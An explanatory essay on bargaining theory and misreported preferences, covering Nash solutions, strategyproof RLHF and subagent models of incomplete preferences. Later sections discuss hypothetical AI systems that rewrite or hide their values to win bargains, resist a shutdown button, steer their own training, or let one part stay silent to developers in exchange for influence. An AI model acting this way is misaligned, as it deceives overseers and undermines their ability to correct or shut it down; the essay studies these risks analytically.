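To see why, suppose Bob gets a share y and reports a utility function v, with v(0) = 0. If he claims to dislike risk, each extra hour adds less than the one before, so the last hour adds no more than the average hour (v′(y) ≤ v(y)/y). So the percentage gain he claims from a little more time, v′(y)/v(y), is at most 1/y. A linear report reaches that limit at every y, so it gets him at least as much time as any other report.

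Alice has the same incentive, but her utility is already linear. They split the time evenly, which is still Pareto-optimal, so Bob's lie shifts time from Alice to him without wasting any.

Bob shouldn't go further and claim to enjoy risk. If he reported (1−x)², the robot could raise the product of the reported gains by tossing a coin to decide who gets all of its time. His true utility would then be 0.5, which is less than he gets by being honest.

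Other bargaining rules invite other lies. The table gives Bob's share of the time when Alice is honest.

| Rule | Bob is honest | Claims not to mind risk | Doubles his numbers | Halves his numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum, equal weights | 25% | Any share (a tie) | 100% | 6% |
| Nash | 33% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38% | 50% | 38% | 38% |
| Egalitarian | 38% | 50% | 17% | 61% |

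If the parties' values are added with equal weights, Bob should exaggerate how much the robot is worth to him. Under the egalitarian solution he should understate it, because that rule gives more time to whoever seems to be gaining less. Neither lie works under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, because they are scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all of Bob's reported values by the same positive number doesn't change the outcome. Scale invariance prevents this one way of cheating, although it describes human bargainers badly.

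### Several goods

When there are several goods, Bob can also lie about which ones he wants. Suppose the robot cleans for one day a week and gardens for another. Alice values the cleaning day at 90 and the gardening day at 10. Bob values them at 60 and 40. Half a day is worth half as much to each of them. If both are honest, Nash's solution gives Bob all of the gardening and a sixth of the cleaning, so Alice gets 75 and Bob gets 50.

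Bob could pretend to care less about gardening, so that accepting it looks like a concession. If he claims to value cleaning at 85 and gardening at 15, he gets all of the gardening and 41 per cent of the cleaning, a share really worth 65 to him. But if he claims 95 and 5, he appears to want cleaning more than Alice does, so he gets five ninths of the cleaning and no gardening, which is worth only 33 to him. His best lie depends on what Alice reports, so he no longer has a dominant strategy.

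In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied a game in which each party submits a utility function and a rule for breaking ties. He found that, for a class of bargaining solutions, the parties can misreport their utility functions and reach the outcome of a market in which both have the same income.

In the robot example, this happens if Alice and Bob both claim to value cleaning at 60 and gardening at 40. Each then gets a share of the robot's time worth 50 points by those values. Alice's share is all cleaning, while Bob's is all of the gardening, worth 40, and 10 points' worth of cleaning. Neither can gain by changing their report, because Nash's solution always gives the other side at least half of what it claims the two days are worth.

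The outcome is the same as if both had been honest. But they could also both claim 90 and 10, in which case Bob would get 67 and Alice 50, and neither could gain by changing their report. Any pair of matching claims between these two cases is also an equilibrium, so the parties can still disagree over which equilibrium to choose. They also need a sensible rule for breaking ties, because when their reports are identical, the robot can't tell from the reports alone that Bob is the one who likes gardening.

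### When it pays to seem cautious

Disliking risk can help a player if an agreement might turn out worse than no agreement, because the other side then has to offer better terms. Roth and Rothblum showed this in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (1982).

For example, suppose a job for the robot has an even chance of earning $12 or causing $4 of damage. Bob would have to pay for the damage, so he and Alice bargain over how much of the $12 he gets. If neither minds risk, Nash's solution gives him $8, and he expects to gain $2 overall. If he claims that losing a dollar feels twice as bad as gaining one feels good, he gets $10 and expects to gain $3. But if he claims that losses feel three times as bad, he would appear to need all $12 just to break even, so there would be no deal.

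The economist Martin Osborne found that a party may want to seem more risk-averse than it is, even in a war of attrition, a simple form of negotiation in which each side waits for the other to give in.

A one-round version shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice and Bob each either hold out for three quarters of the robot's time or give way. They split the time evenly if both give way, and the robot stands idle if both hold out. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, Alice has to give way just often enough to make Bob indifferent between his options, which is half the time if he doesn't mind risk. If his utility is √(1−x), she has to give way 76 per cent of the time, because a cautious Bob won't hold out unless she is likely to give way. Her only reason to choose these odds is that the equilibrium requires them, so I wouldn't expect real negotiators to choose them.

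### What any procedure can achieve

A different procedure might give the parties a reason to be honest. Roger Myerson's *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (1979) explains how to examine all possible procedures at once. Suppose Bob does best under some procedure by telling a certain lie. A designer could add an intermediary that asks Bob for his true values and then tells the lie for him. Bob has no reason to lie to the intermediary, and the outcome is the same as before. So truthful procedures can reach any outcome that other procedures can reach in equilibrium. Economists call this the revelation principle. Myerson then applied a version of Nash's solution to the outcomes that truthful procedures can reach.

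Sometimes it is easy to remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose Alice knows that Bob's utility is either √(1−x) or 1−x, where x is her share of the robot's time. The robot could let Bob choose between a third of its time for certain and a coin toss for all of it. If he dislikes risk, he takes the third, because it is worth 0.58 to him and the coin toss is worth 0.5. If he doesn't mind risk, he takes the coin toss. Either way, both parties get the same expected utility as under Nash's solution with honest reports.

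This works only because Bob has to bear the risk that he claims not to mind. If he could also claim to dislike risk very slightly, by reporting (1−x)^0.99, Nash's solution would give him 49.7 per cent of the time for certain.

### A buyer and a seller

Suppose instead that Bob owns the robot and Alice wants to buy it. It is worth between $0 and $100 to each of them, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own value. If Alice bought the robot whenever she valued it more than Bob did, the average gain from trade would be $16.67, counting cases without a sale as zero.

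Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can achieve this if both sides act in their own interest, both are free to walk away, and nobody else puts in money. The theorem holds whenever the two sides' values are independent and their possible ranges are continuous and overlap.

The problem is that the procedure must reward people for being honest. Suppose Alice values the robot at $60. She could act like someone who values it at $59, and she would be $1 better off than that person whenever she got the robot. To keep her honest, the procedure must make her expected profit exceed a $59 buyer's by at least $1 times the chance that a $59 buyer gets the robot. If every worthwhile sale goes ahead, that chance is 59 per cent, so the difference must be at least 59 cents.

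Adding up these differences from $0 to $60 gives Alice an expected profit of at least $18. This minimum averages $16.67 over all her possible values. By the same argument, Bob also needs $16.67 on average. Together they need $33.33, but trade creates only half of that.

One way to close the gap is to give up the least valuable sales by allowing a sale only if Alice's value exceeds Bob's by some minimum amount.

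| Minimum difference in value | Average gain from trade | Average profit needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16.67 | $33.33 |
| $12.50 | $15.95 | $22.33 |
| $25 | $14.06 | $14.06 |
| $50 | $8.33 | $4.17 |

The gains from a deal cover the cost of getting honest reports only when the parties' values differ by at least $25, a quarter of the range. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can do better here than making the deal only in those cases, which keeps 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 per cent.

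A sealed-bid auction can achieve the same result. Alice and Bob each write down a price, and if hers is at least as high as his, she buys the robot for the average of the two. In one equilibrium, Alice bids two thirds of her value plus $8.33, and Bob asks for two thirds of his value plus $25. If the robot is worth $60 to her and $45 to him, she bids $48.33 and he asks for $55, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have gained them $15 in total.

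Giving people an incentive to bid honestly may not be enough to make them do so. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, an experimental study of sealed-bid bargaining, found that people kept shading their bids even when telling the truth was strictly the best strategy.

An outsider could solve the problem by paying the missing $16.67. Joint ownership can also solve it, as Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987. Suppose Alice and Bob each own half of the robot and want to give it to whoever values it more. Neither knows in advance whether they will be buying or selling. A buyer wants to understate the robot's value and a seller wants to overstate it, so these incentives partly cancel out. Alice and Bob now need a combined average profit of only $8.33 to make honesty worthwhile, and the average gain, still $16.67, is enough to cover it.

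### Lying about beliefs

A shared agent that gives more weight to whoever predicts better creates a reason for its principals to lie about their beliefs. In the cake example, Alice is 90 per cent sure of red and Bob is 90 per cent sure of green. If they report honestly and start with equal weights, the result is a bet from which each expects 27.

Suppose Bob instead claims that red and green are equally likely. He still gets all of a green cake, because Alice gave green only a 10 per cent chance. But a red cake now raises Alice's weight to only 64 per cent, which is less than the two thirds she needs to get all of it. The robot therefore splits a red cake, so Bob expects 29 and Alice's expectation falls to 18.

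Rewarding accurate predictions therefore doesn't remove the incentive to lie, at least when the starting weights are fixed. Bob lies to get cake, and weight is useful to him only if it changes who gets it.

If he wanted as much weight as possible on average, he would exaggerate his confidence instead. Suppose he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain and Alice says 50. If he is honest, his weight relative to hers is multiplied by 1.4 if it rains and 0.6 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.16. If he claims to be certain of rain, his relative weight doubles if it rains and drops to zero if it doesn't, for an average of 1.4.

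*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a scheme for forecasters who want influence. A navigation company asks drivers which of two statements about traffic is right, and each driver reports a probability. The company trains a language model on a weighted average of the reports. It later checks the reports against official traffic data, such as data from California's network of nearly 40,000 road sensors, and adjusts each driver's weight according to their accuracy.

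Hao and Duan prove that their way of adjusting the weights makes honesty the best strategy. They also measure regret, which is how much worse the company does in total than if it had relied on the most accurate driver from the start. Their scheme's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. Under common methods of estimating drivers' reliability, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The same can happen when the company takes the median report, even if everyone is honest, because the median never gives full weight to the most accurate driver.

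The scheme depends on eventually finding out the right answer, which is easier for a traffic jam than for a long-term forecast. It also assumes that drivers want influence or payment for their reports. It doesn't deal with someone like Bob, who has a stake in what the agent does with the forecast.

### Becoming what you claimed to be

Suppose Alice could check Bob's utility function directly. He could no longer lie about his values, but he could change them before she looked. Changing one's values is hard for a person, but an AI system that can edit its own goals might do it easily.

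If Bob really stops minding risk, he raises his utility from 0.58 to 0.71 by his original standards. But he will then make other choices that are bad by those standards. For instance, he would swap his half of the robot's time for a 51 per cent chance of all of it, a gamble he would originally have valued at only 0.51. The change is therefore most attractive just before a bargain that settles nearly everything, because few later choices remain to go wrong.

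One proposal for verifying an AI's values is to replace it with a new system that both sides build together. Each side can watch the construction and confirm what code the new system runs. The old system then hands over its resources and shuts down. This prevents lies about the code, but if the old system changed its values beforehand, the procedure only confirms that the change is real.

Alice could instead insist on basing the bargain on the values Bob had before he had a reason to change them. If Bob is an AI, records of his training might reveal what they were, and a highly capable Alice might work them out from his past behaviour. But an equally capable Bob could put as much effort into hiding them as she puts into finding them. Even if he behaved differently when he was less capable, she might not be able to tell whether his values have changed or he has become better at hiding them.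 His developers could also have chosen his original values with future bargains in mind.

AI systems might agree to reveal their internal workings to each other if the other does the same. A system that refused could expect worse terms, so it would gain little from being able to deceive. This seems the most promising response to misreporting, but it requires someone to be able to read the systems' goals. Even when a neural network's code and parameters are fully visible, its goals may not be.

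Agents could also have a reason to change their own values, since a party with simple, easily understood goals is easier to make a deal with. Companies can merge partly because shareholders on both sides mostly want money. Royal marriages could unite countries because they only had to satisfy two families and could ignore most of their subjects' interests. An agent with complicated values might similarly simplify them to join a powerful coalition, perhaps before it understood what it was giving up. But few agents want to lose most of what they care about, so they have a common interest in agreeing not to compete by simplifying their values.

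### Training one model on many people's feedback

Developers of AI models face a version of this problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labelers compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The usual method pools everyone's comparisons, even if the labelers want different things.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, show what pooling can lose. There are three possible responses:

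| Response | Reward to group 1 | Reward to group 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the groups are equally large, each response wins half of its pooled comparisons against each of the others. The pooled data therefore don't show that B is a compromise, and sampling noise could lead the developer to choose A or C. Adding the two groups' rewards doesn't help either, since all three sums are equal. But if the developer records who made each comparison, it can estimate each group's rewards separately and choose B, for which the product of the two groups' rewards is largest.

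Zhong and colleagues' method estimates the rewards of all groups together, assuming the rewards depend on a small number of shared factors. It then calculates how far off each estimate could be and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 0.7 for each of two groups, but the estimate for group 2 could be off by 0.5. The product of the two rewards could then be as low as 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If another response is certain to give group 1 a reward of 0.5 and group 2 at least 0.4, its product is at least 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the method chooses that response.

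The product depends on where each group's scale starts, which can't be learned from comparisons. Adding 10 to all of group 1's rewards wouldn't change any of its choices, but C would then have the largest product. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point for each group, just as bargainers need a fallback.

Zhong and colleagues' method can also maximise the sum of the rewards or the reward of the worst-off group. For groups whose preferences go in circles, they look for a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons with any alternative. All these results assume honest feedback. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish such methods from newer work that treats labelers as players who may misreport their preferences to influence the model.

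### How much one labeler can change

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a labeler can manipulate these methods. Suppose Alice cares only about a response's detail and Bob only about its friendliness. A balanced response scores 0.5 on both, while a blunt one scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for friendliness.

If Alice and Bob are both honest, the balanced response wins with a total of 1, against 0.75 for the blunt response, and Alice gets 0.5. If she claims to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail, the balanced response appears to be worth nothing to her. Its total falls to 0.5, so the blunt response wins with 0.75, all of which goes to Alice. Kleine Buening and colleagues find that a similar lie works against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler.

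Maximising the product is also vulnerable to misreporting. Suppose Bob gives detail a weight of 0.2 and friendliness a weight of 0.8. With honest reports, the balanced response wins, with a product of 0.25 against 0.11. If Alice claims a weight of −0.8 for friendliness, the balanced response's product drops to 0.05 and the blunt response wins.

One labeler can also greatly reduce total welfare for a very small personal gain. Suppose nine labelers each get 1 from response A and nothing from B, while a tenth gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also contains many semicolons, which nobody cares about. If the tenth labeler claims that the semicolons are worth slightly more than 9, a method that maximises the sum of reported values chooses B, and total welfare falls from 9 to 0.01. This can happen because the method lets one labeler claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. The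 example follows the structure of one by Kleine Buening and colleagues.

### What honesty costs

A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting. A dictatorship is strategyproof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's report matters. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any strategyproof voting rule that has three or more possible winners and doesn't involve chance must be a dictatorship.

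Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose ten labelers each have a favourite response that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. A compromise response is worth nearly 1 to each of them, so its total value is nearly 10, but a dictator would choose their own favourite, which has a total value of about 1. Picking the dictator at random doesn't help. With a hundred labelers, the group could lose 99 per cent of the possible welfare in the same way.

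To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. For each labeler, estimate the weights on the features of a response that best explain that person's choices, along with a margin of error. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.)
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

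A median is hard to manipulate. Suppose five labelers' weights for detail are −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4. If the person at 4 claims 400 instead, the median stays at 1, while the average jumps from 1 to about 80. The person at −2 wants a lower median but can move it only by claiming more than 1, which would raise it.

This argument holds only if the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Suppose only the balanced and blunt responses are available. Alice gives detail a weight of 1 and friendliness 0.4, Bob gives them 0.5 and 1, and Carol gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so the balanced response wins, although Alice slightly prefers the blunt one. If she claims not to care about friendliness, its median falls to 0.1 and the blunt response wins.

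Even when the features are independent, labelers may gain a little by lying, because the algorithm estimates their weights from a limited number of choices. Their gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. The comparisons need to cover every kind of policy the model might adopt, not just the best one, because a lie could push the model toward any of them.

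With k labelers each making n comparisons, the bound on lost welfare has one part proportional to √(d/k) and another proportional to k√(d/n). Adding labelers shrinks the first part but increases the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

The first part shrinks only if the median approaches the average as labelers are added. According to the proof, this happens for any distribution without heavy tails, but that is false for skewed ones. If 60 per cent of people give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it −10, the median is 1 and the average is −3.4, no matter how many people the developer asks. The algorithm would then keep favoring a majority with a mild preference over a minority that cares much more.

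Developers could also use payments to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* describes training schemes based on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which charge people for the loss their reports impose on others. In the example with two responses, Alice gains 0.25 by lying, but Bob loses 0.5. If she had to pay that 0.5, she would be better off telling the truth. The survey also mentions payments that can encourage honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

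### Voting on each question

When there are three or more possible winners, dictatorship is the only strategyproof option, but when there are two, nobody gains by lying in a majority vote. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find a larger family of strategyproof methods. It treats a model's future work as a long list of separate choices between two responses, and uses each labeler's estimated preferences to determine how they would vote on each one.

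When a model has only two possible responses, a labeler gains nothing by exaggerating a preference, because only the side they take matters. The model can follow the majority, or it can give each response with a probability equal to its share of the vote. The second option is the same as picking a labeler at random for each question and giving the response they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can do this, exactly or very nearly, without storing a separate version for each labeler. These results are limited because a real chatbot has countless possible responses.

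Ordinary pooled RLHF can have the same effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if labelers choose consistently and the training questions are representative of the model's later work, pooled RLHF amounts to following a randomly chosen labeler on each question, which would make it strategyproof. But labelers who are sometimes unsure could gain influence by hiding their uncertainty. Someone who would honestly pick a response 70 per cent of the time has more effect by picking it every time.

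*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice (2026)* seems to contradict this. It describes an earlier finding that pooled RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others, and that this gives labelers a reason to lie.

Suppose three people rank three responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. If a response gets a point each time a person prefers it to another response, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. If two of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B drops to 5 and A wins.

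Whether labelers can gain by misreporting their preferences depends on how the model uses the scores. If it always gives the response with the highest score, labelers can gain by understating how much they like the closest rival to their favourite. If it gives each response about as often as people prefer it, understating their liking for the rival only makes the model give worse answers when it has to choose between the rival and something else. Training a model hard to maximise its learned reward is closer to the first case.

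Because voting ignores how strongly people feel, the welfare loss has no limit in the worst case. If nine people slightly prefer a response that is disastrous for a tenth, the vote is still nine to one. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this problem in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Choosing a labeler at random lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, because the data didn't contain such extreme minorities. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strong they were.

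Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data did worse than if the model had chosen between responses by tossing a coin, whether it maximised total welfare, used pooled RLHF or followed a random labeler. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore tested a method that maximises total welfare but guarantees everyone a minimum. Nobody fell below the minimum, but average welfare declined as the minimum rose, mostly because a few people had preferences that were hard to satisfy without making others worse off.

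The guarantee gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, which brings back the incentive to lie. The people in these datasets had little reason to misreport, but if they knew about the guarantee, they could gain more influence over the model by claiming that its usual responses were terrible for them.

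## Can the parts of one system be treated as bargainers?

Alice and Bob are separate people, so it is clear what each of them wants and what happens if one of them refuses a deal. Some theorists apply the same ideas to components, also called subagents, which are parts of one mind or machine to which they attribute separate values. For bargaining theory to apply to a component, it has to meet four conditions:

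- It has stable values of its own. Without them, it has no utility function, so there is no feasible set.
- It has a fallback. Nash's solution divides the gains over what each party would get by withholding agreement, so it has nothing to work with if a party can't withhold anything.
- It has some model of the other parties. Alice can't work out which offers Bob will refuse if she doesn't know that he exists.
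- It has a way to make deals last. Otherwise, a deal survives only as long as nobody would gain by breaking it.

Suppose one component of the robot scores plans by how clean the house will be and another scores them by how much charge the battery will have left. The robot picks the plan with the highest weighted total. The scores often conflict, and the robot behaves like an agent built to carry out a bargain. But the components didn't bargain, because neither can refuse a plan and neither contains any information about the other. The engineers chose the weights, and they could have used Nash's solution to do so.

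### A committee with vetoes

A well-known argument for seeing a single agent as a group starts from incomplete preferences, where the agent neither ranks some pairs of options nor considers them equally good. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an agent that considered the two equally good would swap them freely.

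This agent behaves like a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and each can veto any change that makes it worse off. The agent will therefore add a topping but won't swap one for the other.

Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The committee has one member for each complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers one option to another, all the members do too. If the agent leaves two options unranked, some members prefer the first and others the second, so someone vetoes a swap in either direction. A smaller committee is often enough, and mathematicians call the minimum number of members the order dimension.

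The proof is too general to show much about what is inside the agent. A lookup table with four rows, one for each pizza, could make the same choices. The members have values and vetoes only because the mathematician assigned them, and the proof doesn't require the members to know about each other.

A financial market is a more convincing example of a committee because its members are traders with their own money who can refuse any trade. Two markets with the same prices can respond differently to an offer if different traders hold the wealth, and traders don't vote to give their wealth away. A market's choices therefore depend on its history in a way that a single utility function over its holdings can't represent. Wentworth suggests that human behaviour also depends on history, and that people may resemble committees of utility maximisers too. The representation theorem can't confirm this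 hypothesis about brains.

### A contract about pizza

Wentworth later changed his mind about how long such a committee would last. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the committee's members would sign a contract to give up some of their vetoes, which would turn them into a single utility maximiser.

In their example, David and John have to share a pizza. The table gives the utility of each topping to each of them:

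| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

From time to time, someone offers to replace the pizza John and David have with another one, and they accept only if both prefer it. John would veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so John could promise to allow the first change if David promises to allow the second.

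Whether this helps both of them depends on the offers they expect. Suppose they start with cheese and get four offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The table shows what they end up with.

| Rule | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 3.1% | 18.0% | 10.5% | 68.4% | 3.44 | 3.44 |
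| Both promises always hold | 0.4% | 25.4% | 5.9% | 68.4% | 3.42 | 3.56 |
| David's promise holds with a 52% chance | 0.4% | 20.7% | 10.5% | 68.4% | 3.47 | 3.47 |

If both promises always hold, David loses slightly, because he gives up anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to draw lots when signing the contract. If David's promise takes effect with a probability of 52 per cent, the chance of anchovy is the same as before. The only change is that mushroom becomes less likely and pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom, becomes more likely by the same amount. David and John could get the same result without drawing lots if David gave up his veto only on the last offer.

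The trick works only if the group prefers one option to a second and doesn't rank a third against either. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. If a group's preferences are incomplete but not strongly so, an observer can treat the unranked options as ties and describe the group as a utility maximiser that doesn't swap equally good things. Wentworth's original pepperoni and mushroom agent has preferences of this milder kind, so its two members would gain nothing from a contract.

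Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, unless bargaining over the contract breaks down. They infer that if a market has no single utility function, someone should be able to earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

They also draw a lesson for AI safety. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed building an AI that has no preference between futures in which people press its shutdown button and futures in which they don't, so that it has no reason to interfere with the button. If agents tend to complete their preferences, such an AI might come to prefer one of these futures and so gain a reason to interfere.

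But the contract requires much more of the members than the vetoes did. They have to predict the offers and keep promises they would later rather break. John, for example, would like his veto back once he has mushroom and someone offers anchovy. The members also think ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade, which Wentworth and Lorell admit is odd. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process adjusts the system's preferences in advance. But then the members don't have to bargain at all, because something outside them has already made the changes the contract would have made.

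The argument also assumes that David and John expect the same offers. If David expects many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than John does, there may be no probability that suits both. They might still make a deal by betting on the offers, much as two principals with different beliefs can bet through a shared robot.

### Avoiding bad plans without a committee

Petersen (2023) argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent that compares whole plans can keep its incomplete preferences and still avoid choices that leave it worse off than it needed to be.

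Suppose a single agent ranks the toppings only where David and John agree. It has a mushroom pizza and knows that someone will offer to swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. A committee with vetoes would refuse the first swap and keep the mushroom. Petersen's agent rules out keeping the mushroom because one available plan ends with pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. It can then choose freely between stopping at anchovy and going on to pepperoni.

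Now suppose the agent starts with pepperoni and is offered the swaps in reverse order. An agent that looked only one step ahead might accept anchovy and then mushroom, since it ranks neither swap as a loss. Petersen's agent rules out this plan at the start because keeping the pepperoni is better. If it takes the anchovy anyway, it still won't accept the mushroom, because its rule excludes any plan that was worse than another at the start.

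Petersen proves that this rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, prevents such losses whether the agent knows which offers are coming or only their probabilities. An agent can therefore avoid dominated plans without maximising a utility function. This removes one reason to think that an agent with incomplete preferences has parts that bargain, because a single planner can do what the contract was supposed to do. Bradley reaches a similar conclusion in *Pick the sugar*, using a puzzle about a traveller who must choose between a scuba holiday and a safari but can't compare them.

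The remaining disagreement is about what happens after the agent picks a plan. Petersen imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. It picks one arbitrarily and starts walking. From then on, we can predict where it will go, as if it had preferred that option all along.

Wentworth objected that this doesn't help with a shutdown button, because an agent that arbitrarily picks a plan in which nobody presses the button might then stop people from pressing it. Petersen replied that being free to pick either plan still matters, since the agent has no reason to spend resources on making one outcome more likely than the other. The dispute is about whether a real system that followed the rule would leave the button alone, not about the proofs, and the answer depends on which plans the system considers.

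Petersen also examined agents that run into choices they hadn't foreseen. Suppose the options fall into separate groups, and the agent ranks all the options within each group but none across groups. However many unforeseen choices it encounters, it can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. This result doesn't cover the pizzas, because the toppings don't fall into separate groups when everyone ranks sausage above everything else.

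Incomplete preferences create a problem when gambles are involved. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proposes that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than some possible outcome of the other. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options.

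Suppose a committee of two can either give everything to one member at random, worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, or choose a compromise worth 0.4 to each. The random choice gives each member an expected 0.5, so both vote for it. But neither possible result is better than the compromise for both members, because the loser gets 0.

Researchers are still working on the proposal for AI systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to model an AI that receives shutdown instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) re-examines the assumptions behind Thornley's argument that the shutdown problem is hard.

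### Goals as members of a coalition

Ngo (2024), in *Coalitional agency*, arrives at internal bargaining differently, by asking what happens to an agent's goals as it learns. His example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven. If the believer later decides that neither exists, he could drop the goal or change it into something similar, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. To keep it unchanged, he would have to base his actions on increasingly convoluted guesses about what would be best if heaven existed.

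An intelligent agent therefore has a reason to protect its old goals and a reason to tidy them up. Ngo proposes to model this tension as a bargain, using three assumptions:

- We can treat goals as subagents that pursue their own interests and understand their situation. For example, they try to preserve themselves.
- The agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic. Bargaining between this goal and the others determines how the others change.
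- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

Under the first assumption, components have the values and the understanding of each other that they need to bargain. Ngo admits this is speculative. He finds it plausible for something as large as a worldview, but less plausible for smaller, lower-level goals. His main reason for it is that people find it hard to describe their inner conflicts without attributing some awareness to each side.

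The second assumption is doubtful for neural networks, because training changes them without their consent. Ngo replies that an AI could eventually influence its own training by selecting or creating the data, choosing what to explore, or persuading the people in charge to train it differently. An AI that could do none of these things might still have conflicting goals, but bargaining between them would not affect how they developed.

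Ngo also gives an example of a fallback that a component could have. Suppose one part of an AI shares its developers' values and could easily warn them about the other parts. Those parts might give it more influence so that it has no reason to warn the developers. It could gain this influence without ever sending a warning, just as Alice gets more of the robot's time if she could borrow a neighbour's robot.

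It is harder to see how goals could make a deal last. No court enforces deals within a mind, and a wiser agent may find that its younger self's promises rest on mistakes. The younger self usually couldn't have predicted whether the older one would keep them. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Since self-trust is useful, many agents might settle on keeping such promises. He also notes that a richer and more capable self can often honour old wishes while giving up very little.

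But the argument from self-trust is incomplete. The future self will decide based on what it can gain at that point, and it can't reward or punish a self that no longer exists. It may also distinguish sensible promises from foolish ones, so it could break a foolish promise without destroying all trust. Ngo leaves the existence of a stable habit of keeping promises as a question for research.

If his picture is right, a goal could keep its influence long after more sophisticated goals appeared, because it secured a deal early on. An AI might also resist pressure to reduce its goals to a single simple one. He compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against the advantages of central government.

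### What protects each part after a merger?

In 2025, Ngo added an argument about agents that have already merged. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob minds risk, so that Alice's utility is x, her share of a robot's time, and Bob's is 1−x. A robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will never prefer an even split, whatever the weights. If one weight is larger, the robot will give all its time to that person. If the weights are equal, every division has the same total, and a trivial advantage could make the robot give everything to one side.

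Ngo thinks the underlying problem is that the merged utility function no longer protects Alice's interests separately from Bob's. This is especially risky if Alice and Bob can't foresee all the decisions the robot will face. He therefore suggests that agents bargain over decision-making procedures and look for ones that each side does best by following.

His example is "I cut, you choose". Suppose the robot cleans one day a week and gardens on another. As before, Alice values the cleaning day at 90 and the gardening day at 10, while Bob values them at 60 and 40. If Alice knows nothing about Bob's tastes, she can offer him a choice between five ninths of the cleaning and the rest of the cleaning plus all the gardening. Each bundle is worth 50 to her. Bob takes the second, which is worth 67 to him. Each of them gets at least half of the total by their own valuation, without relying on anything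 the other says.

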